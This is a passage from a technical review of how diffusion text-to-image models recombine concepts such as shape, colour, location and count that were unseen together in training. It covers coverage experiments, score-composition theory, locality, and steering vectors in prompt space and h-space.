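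Counting was also the weak point when the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on about 1,500 captioned images of realistic scenes. As training continued, the model became more accurate on spatial relations but worse at counting. The training included these kinds of request, so the result does not conflict with the finding that spatial relations are the hardest to recombine.

### More combinations or more pictures of each

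Sethi and colleagues used their framework, the Visual Generative Lab, to test whether a developer with a fixed number of training images should show a model many combinations a few times each or a few combinations many times. They trained transformers on 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 combinations of shape and colour. Each training set had 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images, which works out to between 208 and 1,875 per combination.

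For any given total number of training images, covering more combinations helped, even though each combination then had fewer images. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently help. With 10,000 images spread over 24 combinations, the models drew the right shape in the right colour for every held-out combination.

The researchers then varied the numbers of shapes and colours, keeping the total at about 15,000 images. They suggest that the number of colours paired with each shape in training may be what matters. The table also gives the number of shapes paired with each colour, which follows from their figures. An image counts as correct only if both its shape and its colour are right.

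| Shapes × colours | Training combinations | Coverage | Partners per shape | Partners per colour | Accuracy on held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 8 | 25% | 2 | 1 | 38.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 16 | 25% | 2 | 2 | 42.0% |
| 4 × 16 | 16 | 25% | 4 | 1 | 59.1% |
| 4 × 8 | 16 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 89.6% |
| 8 × 16 | 32 | 25% | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | 32 | 50% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| six other settings | 24 to 96 | 50% to 75% | 6 to 12 | 2 to 6 | 100% |

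Accuracy at 25% coverage ranged from 38.4% to 100%, so a coverage percentage means little without the size of the grid. Every setting with at least six partners per shape reached 100%. But the number of partners per shape predicts accuracy barely better than the total number of training combinations, and Sethi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two with only twelve settings. The results for five of the settings, including the 8 × 16 grid at 25%, each come from a single trained model.

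Every colour had to appear in training, so with eight combinations and eight colours, each colour appeared with exactly one shape. If all the blue shapes were circles, a request for a blue square required the model to break a pattern that had no exceptions in training. The 4 × 16 grid at 25% coverage had the same problem. Low coverage in a small grid can therefore unintentionally create one-sided ties between concepts, which may account for part of the low accuracy in those two rows.

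Trained models differ most where coverage is lowest. The 38.4% in the first row has a standard deviation of 38.4 points over three seeds. Which combinations are missing seems to matter less, at least when they are chosen at random. For the 4 × 8 grid at 50% coverage, the researchers drew five sets of training combinations and trained one model on each. Four of the models scored 100% and the fifth scored 87.5%.

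Another set of models, also with a nominal coverage of 25%, shows why that figure needs care. The sampling program drew 8 of the 32 combinations and then added one for each value still missing, which made 11. With only about 3,400 training images in total, the models got shape right 93.2% of the time on held-out combinations and colour right 94.5% of the time. Both were therefore right in at least about 88% of images, against 38.4% for the models trained on 8 combinations and more than four times as many images. The training settings also differed, so the three extra combinations may not explain the whole difference.

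### Coverage for other pairs of properties

The training data for seven other pairs came from the same procedure of drawing combinations and filling in missing values. Each figure below is the share of images of held-out combinations in which the named property was right, averaged over six seeds.

| Pair | Property scored | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour and location | colour | 97.4% | 100% | 100% |
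| colour and count | count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| location and size | size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| location and shape | shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100% |
| location and rotation | rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
| size and shape | size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| shape and count | shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

Most pairs improve greatly with coverage, but results at low coverage differ widely between pairs. A quarter of the grid is nearly enough for colour and location, while location and rotation almost always fail at that level. Each combination had the same number of images here, so higher coverage also meant more images and more training steps, and the table cannot show whether variety or quantity caused the improvement. Sethi and colleagues separated the two by fixing the number of images, but only for colour and shape.

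For colour and count, average count accuracy is about 38% at both 25% and 50% coverage, and then jumps to 97.4%. The two similar averages come from very different results. At 25%, the standard deviation over seeds is 42.2 points, so some models counted well on nearly all the held-out combinations and others on almost none. At 50% it is only 3.5 points, so the models all performed about equally badly. They all had the same missing combinations, and perhaps some of those were difficult for every model. Colour accuracy in the same images rose steadily, from 79.9% to 96.1% to 99.9%.

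Shape and count are the exception to the pattern that more coverage improves accuracy. Shape accuracy stays near 10% because objects touch and merge into a single blob, which happened in 79% of the images at 75% coverage. The program tries to split these blobs before measuring count accuracy, which rose from 69.6% to 83.7% and then fell to 46.4% as coverage increased. The grid has only four shapes and three counts. Its real coverage was 50% when the nominal figure was 25%, and at 75% at most three combinations were left to test. One or two difficult combinations could have caused the drop, so it is weak evidence that more coverage does harm.

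Combinations of size and shape fail because the "size" label sets a radius, and a circle, a square and a triangle with the same radius cover different areas. The model therefore cannot learn one rule for size and apply it to every shape. At 75% coverage, two thirds of the size errors were triangles of one radius, which the models drew about 8% too large. A combination can thus be hard even when both concepts are familiar, because one concept looks different when combined with another.

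### When one requested value is out of range

A model can recombine properties very well when it has seen most of the combinations and every individual value in training. Sethi and colleagues trained one model on 75% of the 3,200 combinations of five sizes, 20 locations, four shapes and eight colours. About 800 combinations were left out, and the model got all four properties right in every image it generated of them.

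Asking for a location outside the trained region reduced accuracy on other factors as well as location, as it had in the models that took only a size and a location. Shape accuracy fell to 32.0% and size accuracy to 79.5%, even though the requested shapes and sizes were familiar. Colour accuracy stayed at 100%. Two models without the colour factor had the same weakness, with shape accuracy of 20.4% and 59.9%. In the model with all four factors, 65% of the images contained a malformed object that matched no shape.

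The damage was mostly one-way. When the requested size was outside the training range, the model still got location, shape and colour right 100% of the time, even though it got the size right only 54.6% of the time. But a request for an unfamiliar location changed how well the model drew a familiar shape. This dependence makes it difficult to treat the properties as separate abilities and simply multiply their success rates.

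Sethi and colleagues also tested eight pre-trained generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the much newer FLUX.2 klein, on one property at a time. The prompts asked for a certain number of red circles, a circle of a certain size or in a certain part of the image, or an arrow pointing in a certain direction. FLUX.2 klein did best on count (58.0%), location (89.4%) and rotation (74.4%). None of the eight did better than chance on size. When a prompt asked for a circle 100 pixels wider, the circle became only about 1 to 8 pixels wider on average.

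These tests covered one property at a time, and the generators' training data are unknown, so the results do not show how the generators handle unseen pairings. They still matter for testing pairings, because if a model cannot draw a circle of a requested size when size is the only requirement, its failure to draw a large circle in the requested corner is not evidence that it has trouble combining size and position.

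### Where the two frameworks agree

Both MOSAIC and the Visual Generative Lab show that accuracy on unseen combinations falls as more combinations are left out of training. Their results seem to differ on whether extra images help. Jeong and colleagues found that they do, while Sethi and colleagues found no consistent benefit once the set of combinations was fixed. This is partly because they tested different ranges. At a given coverage, Jeong and colleagues multiplied the number of images by ten, and Sethi and colleagues by three. MOSAIC scenes also contain several objects in varying places, whereas the colour and shape experiment has one object in the centre of the image. A model may well need more images to learn the harder scenes, whichever combinations are left out.

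Direction and colour were also the hardest pair to recombine in MOSAIC, whereas recombining location and colour was nearly perfect in the Visual Generative Lab at the lowest coverage. These two spatial tasks are very different. In MOSAIC, the model has to place one object relative to another, and the direction is one of ten labels with no built-in order. In the Visual Generative Lab, it places a single object at numerical coordinates, so nearby locations have similar inputs.

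The form of the request can greatly affect accuracy. When Sethi and colleagues replaced the numbers with sentences encoded by CLIP, accuracy on sizes between the trained ones fell from 96.8% to 13.3% (with one trained model). In MOSAIC, the same kind of encoder helped with unseen pairs. The first test covered new values of a number and the second covered new pairs of familiar values, so both results can be right. Neither framework's accuracy would necessarily carry over to a model that takes ordinary prompts.

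Removing diagonals affects every value equally, whereas random sampling spreads the gaps unevenly, especially in a small grid. A deliberate tie, such as the one between blue and circle, differs from both. It left 30 of 54 combinations (56%) in training, and prompting failed, although random gaps in colour and shape did little harm at that level of coverage. The number of values each one was paired with explains this better than coverage does, because at the back the circle had only one colour and blue had only one shape. But that number doesn't fully predict the outcome either. In the first training set of Okawa and colleagues, blue also appeared with only one shape, and the model still learned to draw blue triangles.

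## Why recombination works when it does

A model that reached the lowest possible loss on its training images could only reproduce those images. The new images a model generates, including new combinations of concepts, therefore depend on how it falls short of a perfect fit.

### Why a perfect fit only copies

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, write out the score that a perfect model would learn. With a finite training set, the noisy images at step $t$ form a sum of bell curves, one centred on each training image $\varphi$ after the shrinking that comes with the noise. The score is

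$$s_t(x) = \frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_{\varphi} W_t(\varphi \mid x)\,\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\varphi - x\big)$$

where $W_t(\varphi \mid x)$ is the probability that the noisy image $x$ started out as $\varphi$. Every training image pulls on $x$, and the likeliest ones pull hardest. As $x$ drifts toward one of them, that image's weight grows and its pull gets stronger, until a single training image wins and the sampler reproduces it.

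If the model takes captions, the sum covers only the images with the requested caption, so the formula gives no score for an unseen combination.

### Assembling a picture from familiar patches

Convolutional networks have two built-in limits that prevent a perfect fit. The first is locality, which means that the output at a pixel depends only on a neighbourhood around it. The second is equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the same filters slide over the whole image. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best score that a network can compute under these limits. Their formula is much like the one for a perfect fit, except that each pixel has its own weights, based on how closely the patch around it matches patches from the training images. Distant parts of a picture can therefore be pulled toward different training images, producing a mosaic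 of familiar patches. With equivariance, a patch can also end up somewhere it never was in training.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect model can draw only those two, but a model with 3-by-3 neighbourhoods can draw any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its neighbourhood. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with image size.

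The theory predicts individual pictures without training a network. Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with convolutional networks trained on four small image collections, giving both the same starting noise. The median $r^2$ between prediction and output was 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the network and the collection, where 1 is a perfect match. But they had to set the neighbourhood size from measurements of the trained networks. The neighbourhood shrinks as the noise clears, to less than about five pixels late in sampling. The network therefore fills in the details of distant parts of the picture separately, which also explains trousers with three legs.

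The patch theory fits less well for networks with attention, which connects distant parts of an image. For a U-Net with attention, the theory's median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect-fit formula. Text-to-image generators rely heavily on attention, so the theory can explain only part of what they do.

The patch mosaic account also leaves out the prompt. In the opening example, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues tied blue to the circle at the back, but the front shape could still be a blue square, so the training images contained blue corners and straight blue edges. A patch mosaic could have included a blue square, yet the model failed when prompted for one at the back. This suggests, though nobody has tested it this way, that the model had suitable patches but lacked a way to get from the prompt to the right arrangement of them.

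### Adding and subtracting scores

One way to satisfy two requests at once is to compute a score for each and add the scores. In *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) study when this works. In their running example, pictures from one distribution, $p_1$, have a single object in the lower left corner, pictures from another, $p_2$, have a single object in the upper right, and the goal is a picture with both objects.

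Multiplying the two probabilities cannot give that result, since each distribution assigns zero probability to any picture with two objects. Bradley and colleagues instead define success by what each distribution should contribute. For each $p_i$ they choose a function $\Pi_i$ that extracts one aspect of a picture, such as the pixels around the lower left corner. A distribution $\hat p$ is a projective composition if, for every $i$,

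$$\Pi_i \sharp \hat p = \Pi_i \sharp p_i$$

The symbol $\sharp$ means "apply the function to pictures drawn from the distribution". In the example, the lower left corner of the combined pictures must be distributed as in $p_1$ and the upper right corner as in $p_2$. The definition specifies the conditions the combined distribution must meet but not how to construct it, and for some choices no such distribution exists.

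The method they analyse starts from a background distribution $p_b$, here an empty scene, and adds the difference that each condition makes to its score:

$$s(x) = s_b(x) + \sum_i \big(s_i(x) - s_b(x)\big)$$

They prove that this produces a projective composition if the distributions are factorized conditionals. That requires splitting the pixels into non-overlapping regions, one region $M_i$ for each condition and one for the rest of the background, such that:

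- in pictures from $p_i$, the pixels inside $M_i$ are independent of those outside it;
- in pictures from $p_b$, all the regions are independent of one another;
- outside $M_i$, pictures from $p_i$ have the same distribution as pictures from $p_b$.

Each condition changes only its own region of the image. Diffusion adds noise to each pixel independently, so the regions stay separate at every noise level, and an ordinary sampler can use the combined score from start to finish.

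A picture with just two pixels is enough to see the arithmetic. Let the first pixel be the lower left corner and the second the upper right, with 1 for an object and 0 for empty space. The background is always $(0,0)$, the first condition gives $(1,0)$ and the second $(0,1)$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and nothing shrinks, the score of each distribution is its clean picture minus $x$, divided by $\sigma^2$. The formula then gives

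$$\frac{(0,0)-x}{\sigma^2} + \frac{(1,0)}{\sigma^2} + \frac{(0,1)}{\sigma^2} = \frac{(1,1)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

which leads to $(1,1)$, a picture with both objects. Adding $s_1$ and $s_2$ without the background terms gives $\big((1,1)-2x\big)/\sigma^2$, which leads to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, two half-bright ghosts.

The choice of background matters just as much. Many earlier methods subtract the score of an unconditional model, which here would draw one object at a random location. Subtracting it also makes $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ the most probable picture. Bradley and colleagues saw a similar failure with CLEVR, a program that renders simple 3D objects. With an empty background, they could combine single-object distributions into scenes with several objects, until shadows and overlaps began to spoil the result. With the unconditional background, requests for many objects often produced none. The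 unconditional background worked much better when the training scenes had one to five objects and each condition fixed only one object's location. The other objects then look much the same with or without the condition, so the third requirement roughly holds.

### When two concepts affect the same pixels

The colours of CLEVR objects show how the conditions can fail. Yellow objects combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta ones, but not with brown, grey, green or red ones. Of the red, green and blue channels in each pixel, a yellow object differs from the grey background mainly in the blue one. Yellow combines well with colours whose blue channel is similar to the background's, because the two colours then change different channels. In a simpler test with flat squares, adding the scores for red and yellow always produced a single yellow square.

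Concepts in photographs overlap too. Bradley and colleagues added the scores for "photo of a dog" and "photo of a horse" in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a large open text-to-image model. Both prompts controlled the subject of the picture, and the result was not what the researchers had asked for. They got a good result when they combined a dog with a red hat.

A blue square may pass the test even though its colour and shape affect the same pixels, because the regions need not consist of pixels. Bradley and colleagues extend the theorem to any smooth, reversible change of variables. If a picture can be rewritten as a list of features in which some numbers encode the colour, others encode the shape, and the three requirements hold for those numbers, then the same formula defines the correct combination, even if nobody knows what the features are.

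The extended theorem does not guarantee that a sampler can reach the combination. Noise that is independent for each pixel is usually not independent for each feature, so adding the scores of noisy pictures no longer gives the score of the noisy combination. The guarantee holds only when the change of variables is a rotation or reflection. In the colour experiment, the theorem implies that all pairs of colours combine correctly without noise, but both the original sampler and more elaborate ones failed on many pairs.

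### Exact scores and learned scores

These proofs assume exact scores, which a trained network only approximates. In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) argue that this approximation error is often the larger problem. If a combined picture is very improbable under each of the original distributions, the network has hardly ever trained on anything like it. For example, there is no reason to expect a model trained on single objects to be accurate on a half-finished picture of two. They conjecture that in some such settings no change to the sampling procedure can efficiently produce the combination, and in their experiments one sophisticated correction made the errors worse. The successful CLEVR scenes show that learned scores are sometimes accurate enough, so the conjecture can't apply to every unseen combination.

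Even with exact scores, a sampler can produce the wrong distribution when the regions are not separate. Soiffer and colleagues give an example with two bell curves, combined by multiplying the square roots of their densities. If the variances are 0.1 and 10, the correct combination has a variance of about 0.2, but a sampler that averages the two scores at each noise level produces samples with a variance of 1.

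Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, trained models on pictures of two handwritten digits side by side and held out some pairs. For eight held-out pairs, a diffusion model made 323 errors when it received both digits together and 171 when the researchers added separate scores for the left and right digits. For flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, errors fell from 158 to 99. Using separate scores for only the first 15% of the diffusion steps gave much of the benefit, raising accuracy from 87.2% to 92.5%. This suggests that the model determines the pairing while the picture is still mostly noise.

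Gaudi and colleagues found the opposite with coloured digits when some combinations were missing from training. Adding scores did much worse than a joint request. Under the theory, this is likely because a digit and its colour share the same pixels, whereas two digits side by side occupy separate halves of the picture. The two training sets also had different gaps, so this comparison is only suggestive.

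### Asking one model for more objects than it has seen

Users normally give one model the whole request instead of adding scores themselves. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) asks whether a single network can learn the same separation. She calls a conditional score local if its value at each pixel depends only on certain other pixels and certain parts of the request. For a scene with several objects, those would be nearby pixels and the label for the nearest object.

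A distribution over images splits into independent regions, each controlled by one condition, exactly when the score in each region depends only on that region's pixels and condition. If the regions are independent, the logarithm of the probability is a sum with one term per region, so changing a pixel affects only its own region's term. Conversely, if the score in one region never changes with the pixels of another, the logarithm must split into such a sum. Real scenes only approximate this independence, but the approximation improves as the noise increases.

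Bradley tested the idea by training U-Nets of 124 million weights on CLEVR scenes with a few objects and asking for more. The models received locations as labels, in one of three formats:

- a 16-by-16 grid that marks every object in the scene;
- the same grid with only one object marked, chosen at random;
- a list with ten slots, in which each object's coordinates go into a random slot.

The table gives the largest number of objects each model could handle. Bradley's generous rule for success is that, for every number up to the limit, the model should produce the requested number of objects at least half the time and come within two of it at least 90% of the time. The classifier that counted the objects only counts up to ten.

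| Labels | Network | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 | Trained on 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, all objects marked | standard | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid, one object marked | standard | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List, all objects | standard | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid, one object marked | local | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List, all objects | local | not tested | 9 | not tested |

The first format clearly succeeded. After training on at most three objects, the model drew exactly seven in 79% of its pictures when asked for seven. The failure with only one object marked in training is unsurprising, because even a request with two locations was new to the model. The result for the list is more informative, because the list contains the same information as the full grid and the training scenes were the same. A likely reason for the difference is that a location always has the same cell in the grid but can occupy any of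 ten slots in the list, so the network has to learn which place each label refers to for every slot.

To test for locality, Bradley removed one location label at a time and measured how much the network's prediction changed at each requested location. In the successful model, each label mainly affected its own location while the noise was high. In the other two, labels affected distant locations or had little effect on their own. Across a wider set of models and at different stages of training, the more local the labels' influence was, the further a model could go beyond the numbers of objects in its training scenes. At low noise, all the models relied on nearby pixels and largely ignored the labels. This agrees with the results for digit pairs, where the early, high-noise steps also mattered most.

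A correlation could arise because successful models become local for some other reason, so Bradley changed the network itself. The local version denoises one small patch at a time, using only the patch, its position in the picture and the labels that fall inside it. With the same training data and labelling method, the limit for the second format rose from two objects to nine. When she enlarged the patches to cover the whole picture, the failure returned. Even a local network trained only on single objects could draw five, though some merged.

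This is strong evidence that locality can cause success in this setting, but the local networks were imprecise. When asked for nine objects, the network with the grid drew exactly nine in 34% of its pictures and ten in another 31%. The network with the list drew nine or more in only 43% of its pictures, below Bradley's threshold of half. It also often misplaced objects, even when asked for three or fewer.

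The experiment also does not show why ordinary networks become local. As Bradley notes, Lukoianov and colleagues attribute locality to the statistics of images, while Kamb and Ganguli attribute it to the network's design. She expects both to contribute.

### From marked locations to ordinary prompts

Marked locations make the problem unusually easy, because each label comes with its own region of the picture. Bradley trained a model on scenes with one to five objects, giving it only the colours to include and not their locations. The model could extend to seven colours by a weaker standard, with all seven appearing in 16 of 64 pictures. Since the labels didn't tie objects to regions, this hints at some separation in the network's internal features.

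The evidence from written prompts is even weaker. Bradley gave SDXL a prompt that assigned a dog, a horse and a cat to the left, middle and right of the picture, then removed the words from the encoded prompt one at a time. Each word influenced different parts of the picture almost equally, and the model rarely put all three animals in their assigned positions. The success with extra objects at marked locations may therefore not carry over to written prompts.

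Bradley also looked for separation inside SDXL. If two concepts use separate features, the changes they cause in the network's activations should be at right angles, with a cosine similarity of zero. The average similarity was 0.41 to 0.47 for concepts of the same kind, such as two animals, and 0.27 to 0.33 for concepts of different kinds, such as an animal and an art style, which shows some separation but is far from a right angle. Similarity for same-kind concepts was 1.4 to 1.6 times that for different-kind concepts inside the network and 1.42 times in the finished pixels, so the internal features were at best only slightly better separated than the pixels. Even right angles would not prove independence, and Bradley presents these results as preliminary.

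### What tied concepts leave undecided

All these explanations rely on each condition having its own effect. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026), a paper on robot control, states that a model can generalise to unseen combinations only if it can learn the effect of each factor independently. None of the experiments on scores and locality tied two concepts together, so applying their results to the blue circle is an inference.

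When every blue shape at the back is a circle, asking for blue there also changes the shape. This violates the third requirement for factorized conditionals, even in a feature space that separates colour from shape perfectly. Adding the exact scores for "blue at the back" and "square at the back" would not help either, because no training picture fits both.

A small calculation shows what the data leave open. Suppose that inside the network the back colour contributes a vector $a$ and the back shape a vector $b$, and that the picture depends on their sum. The training data constrain five sums:

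$$a_{\text{blue}}+b_{\text{circle}},\quad a_{\text{red}}+b_{\text{triangle}},\quad a_{\text{red}}+b_{\text{square}},\quad a_{\text{green}}+b_{\text{triangle}},\quad a_{\text{green}}+b_{\text{square}}$$

Adding any vector $k$ to $a_{\text{blue}}$ and subtracting it from $b_{\text{circle}}$ leaves all five sums and the training loss unchanged. But it changes the sum for a blue square, $a_{\text{blue}}+b_{\text{square}}$, by $k$. The data are therefore equally compatible with a network that draws a blue square and one that draws something else.

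Red circles at the back would remove the ambiguity, because the missing sum would follow from three known ones:

$$a_{\text{blue}}+b_{\text{square}} = (a_{\text{blue}}+b_{\text{circle}}) - (a_{\text{red}}+b_{\text{circle}}) + (a_{\text{red}}+b_{\text{square}})$$

This may be why the first training set of Okawa and colleagues was sufficient even though blue appeared with only one shape. It included a large red circle and a large blue circle, which differ only in colour. In their other training set, the same arithmetic would give the effect of the second digit only by combining all four labels, and the model failed. A network can therefore fail to find the answer even when the data determine it in principle.

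Models don't always fail when the training data leave the answer undetermined. Sethi and colleagues' two grids with only one shape per colour have the same kind of ambiguity, yet the models still got many held-out combinations right. Results on the smaller grid varied widely between seeds, as expected if the training data leave the choice to chance.

The overlapping shapes gave the models one more way to learn about blue. It appeared with every shape at the front, so a network that treated the word "blue" the same way in both slots could have learned its effect there and applied it at the back. Prompting still failed, so the trained models evidently did not use this information enough. The calculation does not rule out that the same network could draw a blue square at the back if it received a suitable vector from a source other than the prompt.

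## Steering to concepts that were always paired in training

Steering gives the image network a vector that no caption produces. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues tried it on the models whose training data tied blue to circles at the back, to see whether they could draw a blue square there after prompts had failed. They computed the vector from pictures of that combination, so steering uses information that a prompt lacks, which affects what a success can prove.

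### Finding the vector

Suppose the target is a blue square behind a red circle. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Collect pictures of a blue square behind a red circle, and call this set $\mathcal{Z}$. For a held-out combination, the pictures have to come from outside the model's training data.
2. Choose a starting prompt $y_s$ and attach it to every picture in $\mathcal{Z}$. It can describe the target or some other combination.
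3. Freeze all the weights, and add a vector $v$ to the numbers at one point inside the model. At first, every entry of $v$ is zero.
4. Add noise to a picture from $\mathcal{Z}$, let the network guess the noise, and adjust $v$ slightly to reduce the error. Repeat this for 5,000 steps.
5. To generate a picture, start from fresh random noise with the same starting prompt, and add the finished $v$ at every denoising step.

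The fourth step minimises the loss

$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \in \mathcal{Z},\,t,\,\varepsilon}\,\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y_s, v)\big\|^2$$

This is the ordinary training loss, except that the average covers only the target pictures, and only $v$ changes while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed.

A lower loss on these pictures helps generation because the noise estimate also gives the score. If the network estimates the noise in noisy pictures of blue squares more accurately, its score at those pictures points more directly toward blue squares, and the sampler follows the score. Generation can still fail, because the optimisation covers only noisy versions of the target pictures, and a sampler that starts from random noise may pass through half-finished pictures that resemble none of them.

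The vector $v$ starts at zero, so steering is at first identical to prompting with $y_s$. If $y_s$ already describes the target, the final $v$ is a correction to that prompt, and we can compare images generated with and without it.

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) had already introduced a similar method, textual inversion, in *An Image is Worth One Word*. It teaches a frozen text-to-image model a new word. They took three to five pictures of one object, such as a favourite toy, and optimised the vector for an invented word until captions containing it helped the model denoise those pictures. They too used 5,000 steps, on a model with 1.4 billion weights. A user can then use the new word in an ordinary sentence to ask for the toy on a beach.

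Textual inversion changes one token's vector before the text encoder processes the caption. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues add their vector later, either to the encoder's whole output or inside the image network. Gal and colleagues used textual inversion to make pictures of objects that are hard to describe in words, whereas Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues wanted a blue square, which is easy to describe in words the model had already seen in its captions.

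Each steering vector is made for one target combination in one trained model. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used 100 target pictures per vector in their face experiments, but do not state the number for the coloured shapes. As in their other tests, they report the mean over four models of 3.7 million weights each, with 100 scored pictures per test. If each model contributes 100 pictures and the true success rate is 50%, chance alone moves that mean by about 2.5 percentage points, and differences between the trained models add to this.

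### Two places to add it

Steering in prompt space adds a vector $v_p$ to the encoded text, so the image network receives $\mathcal{E}(y_s) + v_p$ instead of $\mathcal{E}(y_s)$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the text encoder. The encoder turns each caption into ten vectors of 512 numbers, so $v_p$ has 5,120 numbers.

Steering in h-space adds the vector $v_h$ to the output of the U-Net's narrowest layer. That layer holds 128 numbers for each cell of an 8-by-8 grid laid over the picture, so $v_h$ has 8,192 numbers. The name "h-space" comes from *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022), which proposed using this layer to control what a diffusion model draws.

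The two vectors are only 0.14% and 0.22% of the size of the network, measured by its number of weights, and both stay constant through all 1,000 denoising steps. For h-space this follows *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), which uses a single vector per concept because a direction in this layer keeps roughly the same meaning from step to step. In one of its examples, the prompt is just "a photo of a face", and the vector has to supply the missing gender. For the tied shapes, a prompt such as a blue square behind a red circle is already complete, and the vector has to compensate for the network's failure to follow it.

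The starting prompt matters less when steering in prompt space than in h-space. Because $v_p$ can take any value, the sum $\mathcal{E}(y_s) + v_p$ can become any array of ten vectors, whatever $y_s$ was, so the prompt only determines where the search begins. In h-space, the original prompt still enters the network unchanged, and its effects can help or hinder steering with $v_h$. This agrees with the results on tied concepts, where accuracy in prompt space hardly depended on the starting prompt, while h-space steering worked best from a prompt that described the target.

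The design of this U-Net suggests another reason for the difference. The caption enters through cross-attention in the middle block, and $v_h$ is added to that block's output, so any effect $v_p$ has on the picture must pass through the point where $v_h$ acts. But in cross-attention, each location draws on the altered text according to what is already forming there, so the effect of $v_p$ can follow the back shape wherever it is. The vector $v_h$ adds the same numbers to the same cells in every picture, even though the shapes' positions vary.

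If this is right, the problem with h-space steering is that its vector is constant, not that it acts in the wrong layer. Its vector is also the larger of the two, so having too few adjustable numbers is unlikely to be the problem. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) describes directions that can differ at each denoising step, which would remove part of the restriction. The paper also cautions that h-space determines most of an image's high-level content but does not specify the image completely. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest as possible explanations the difference in size, how well each space separates the concepts, and the fact that the bottleneck output changes from step to step while the encoded text does not. They did not test these explanations against each other.

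### Steering when nothing is missing

Before tying any concepts together, the researchers tested both forms of steering on models trained on all 54 combinations. They started from the prompt "a green triangle behind a red triangle" and steered toward targets that differed from it in more and more concepts. Steering in prompt space and prompting directly for the target were each right more than 90% of the time. Steering in h-space became less accurate as more concepts had to change.

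As an exception to that decline, h-space steering did better on targets with two identical shapes than on other targets with equally many changes. Every trained model showed this, so Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues attribute it to the dataset. It could also arise because the steering vector cannot adjust to each shape's position. A vector could turn two triangles into two circles by applying the same change everywhere, without locating either shape. Turning them into a circle and a square requires different changes in two places, which vary from picture to picture. Repeating the test from a prompt with two different shapes would help distinguish these explanations.

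Steering in h-space was less accurate when the finished vector was longer. The researchers conclude from this that the reachable combinations lie close to the starting prompt in h-space. They found no such pattern in prompt space.

The final loss was a poorer guide, even though the optimisation works by reducing it, since some vectors with a high loss steered accurately. This is likely because the loss averages over all noise levels, including late steps where the network mainly refines fine detail, whereas shapes and colours form much earlier. A low loss therefore does not show that a vector works, so anyone using this method has to generate pictures and look at them.

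The baseline also determined the setup of the later tests. Unless the researchers say otherwise, they start from a prompt that describes the target, which gave h-space steering its best results. The h-space results in these tests are therefore close to a best case. Prompting and steering use the same words in this setup, so the only difference between them is the vector.

Steering has no general advantage over prompting. When only the target combination was missing from training, prompting was the most accurate method in all three examples tested, with prompt-space steering close behind. The results of h-space steering varied with the starting prompt. Steering is only worth using when prompting fails, as it does when the concepts were always paired in training.

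### Blue if and only if circle

The researchers tested whether the models trained on the tied data could generate one of the tied concepts without the other. Some targets had a blue triangle or square at the back, and others had a red or green circle there. The researchers averaged the results over six randomly chosen combinations.

Prompting failed for both kinds of target, but steering reached both and worked better in prompt space than in h-space. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call the accuracy "moderately high". They plot the values without printing the numbers, so the ranking of the methods is much more certain than the size of the differences between them.

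In their abstract, which covers all their experiments, they write more optimistically that concepts "often remain reliably reachable through steering". In a summary for general readers, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues say that such interventions "can at times succeed" where prompting fails. For tied concepts, the second wording seems closer to the evidence, since a method with moderately high accuracy still gets a good number of pictures wrong.

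An average over several targets and four models can also hide uneven results. An accuracy of 50% could mean that every model draws every target half of the time, or that the models always draw three of the targets and never the other three. The earlier calculation showed that tied training data leave the network's response to a blue square undetermined, so models with different seeds might respond differently. Without results for each model, we can't tell whether steering works moderately well in all of them or very well in some.

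The scoring also treats all wrong pictures alike. Suppose a model is asked for a blue square at the back. The tie overrode the shape if the model draws a blue circle, and the colour if it draws a green square. Comparing how often each error occurs would show which of the two concepts had more influence on the network.

The vector can be pictured as correcting the error in the earlier calculation. Because "blue" and "circle" always appeared together in training, an arbitrary vector $k$ could shift from the contribution of "circle" to that of "blue", making the sum for a blue square wrong by $k$. Steering could fix this by adding $-k$, which the optimisation can find only because it has pictures of blue squares.

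This account makes predictions that go beyond the published results. The sum for a blue triangle is off by the same $k$, so a vector found for blue squares should also work for blue triangles. The sum for a red circle is off by $-k$, so the negative of that vector should help there. These predictions could fail, because a real network is not a simple sum and a vector with thousands of adjustable numbers could instead encode one whole scene. But the test is easy to run, and a vector that worked for several targets would be much better evidence that the model represents colour and shape separately than a vector that worked for only one.

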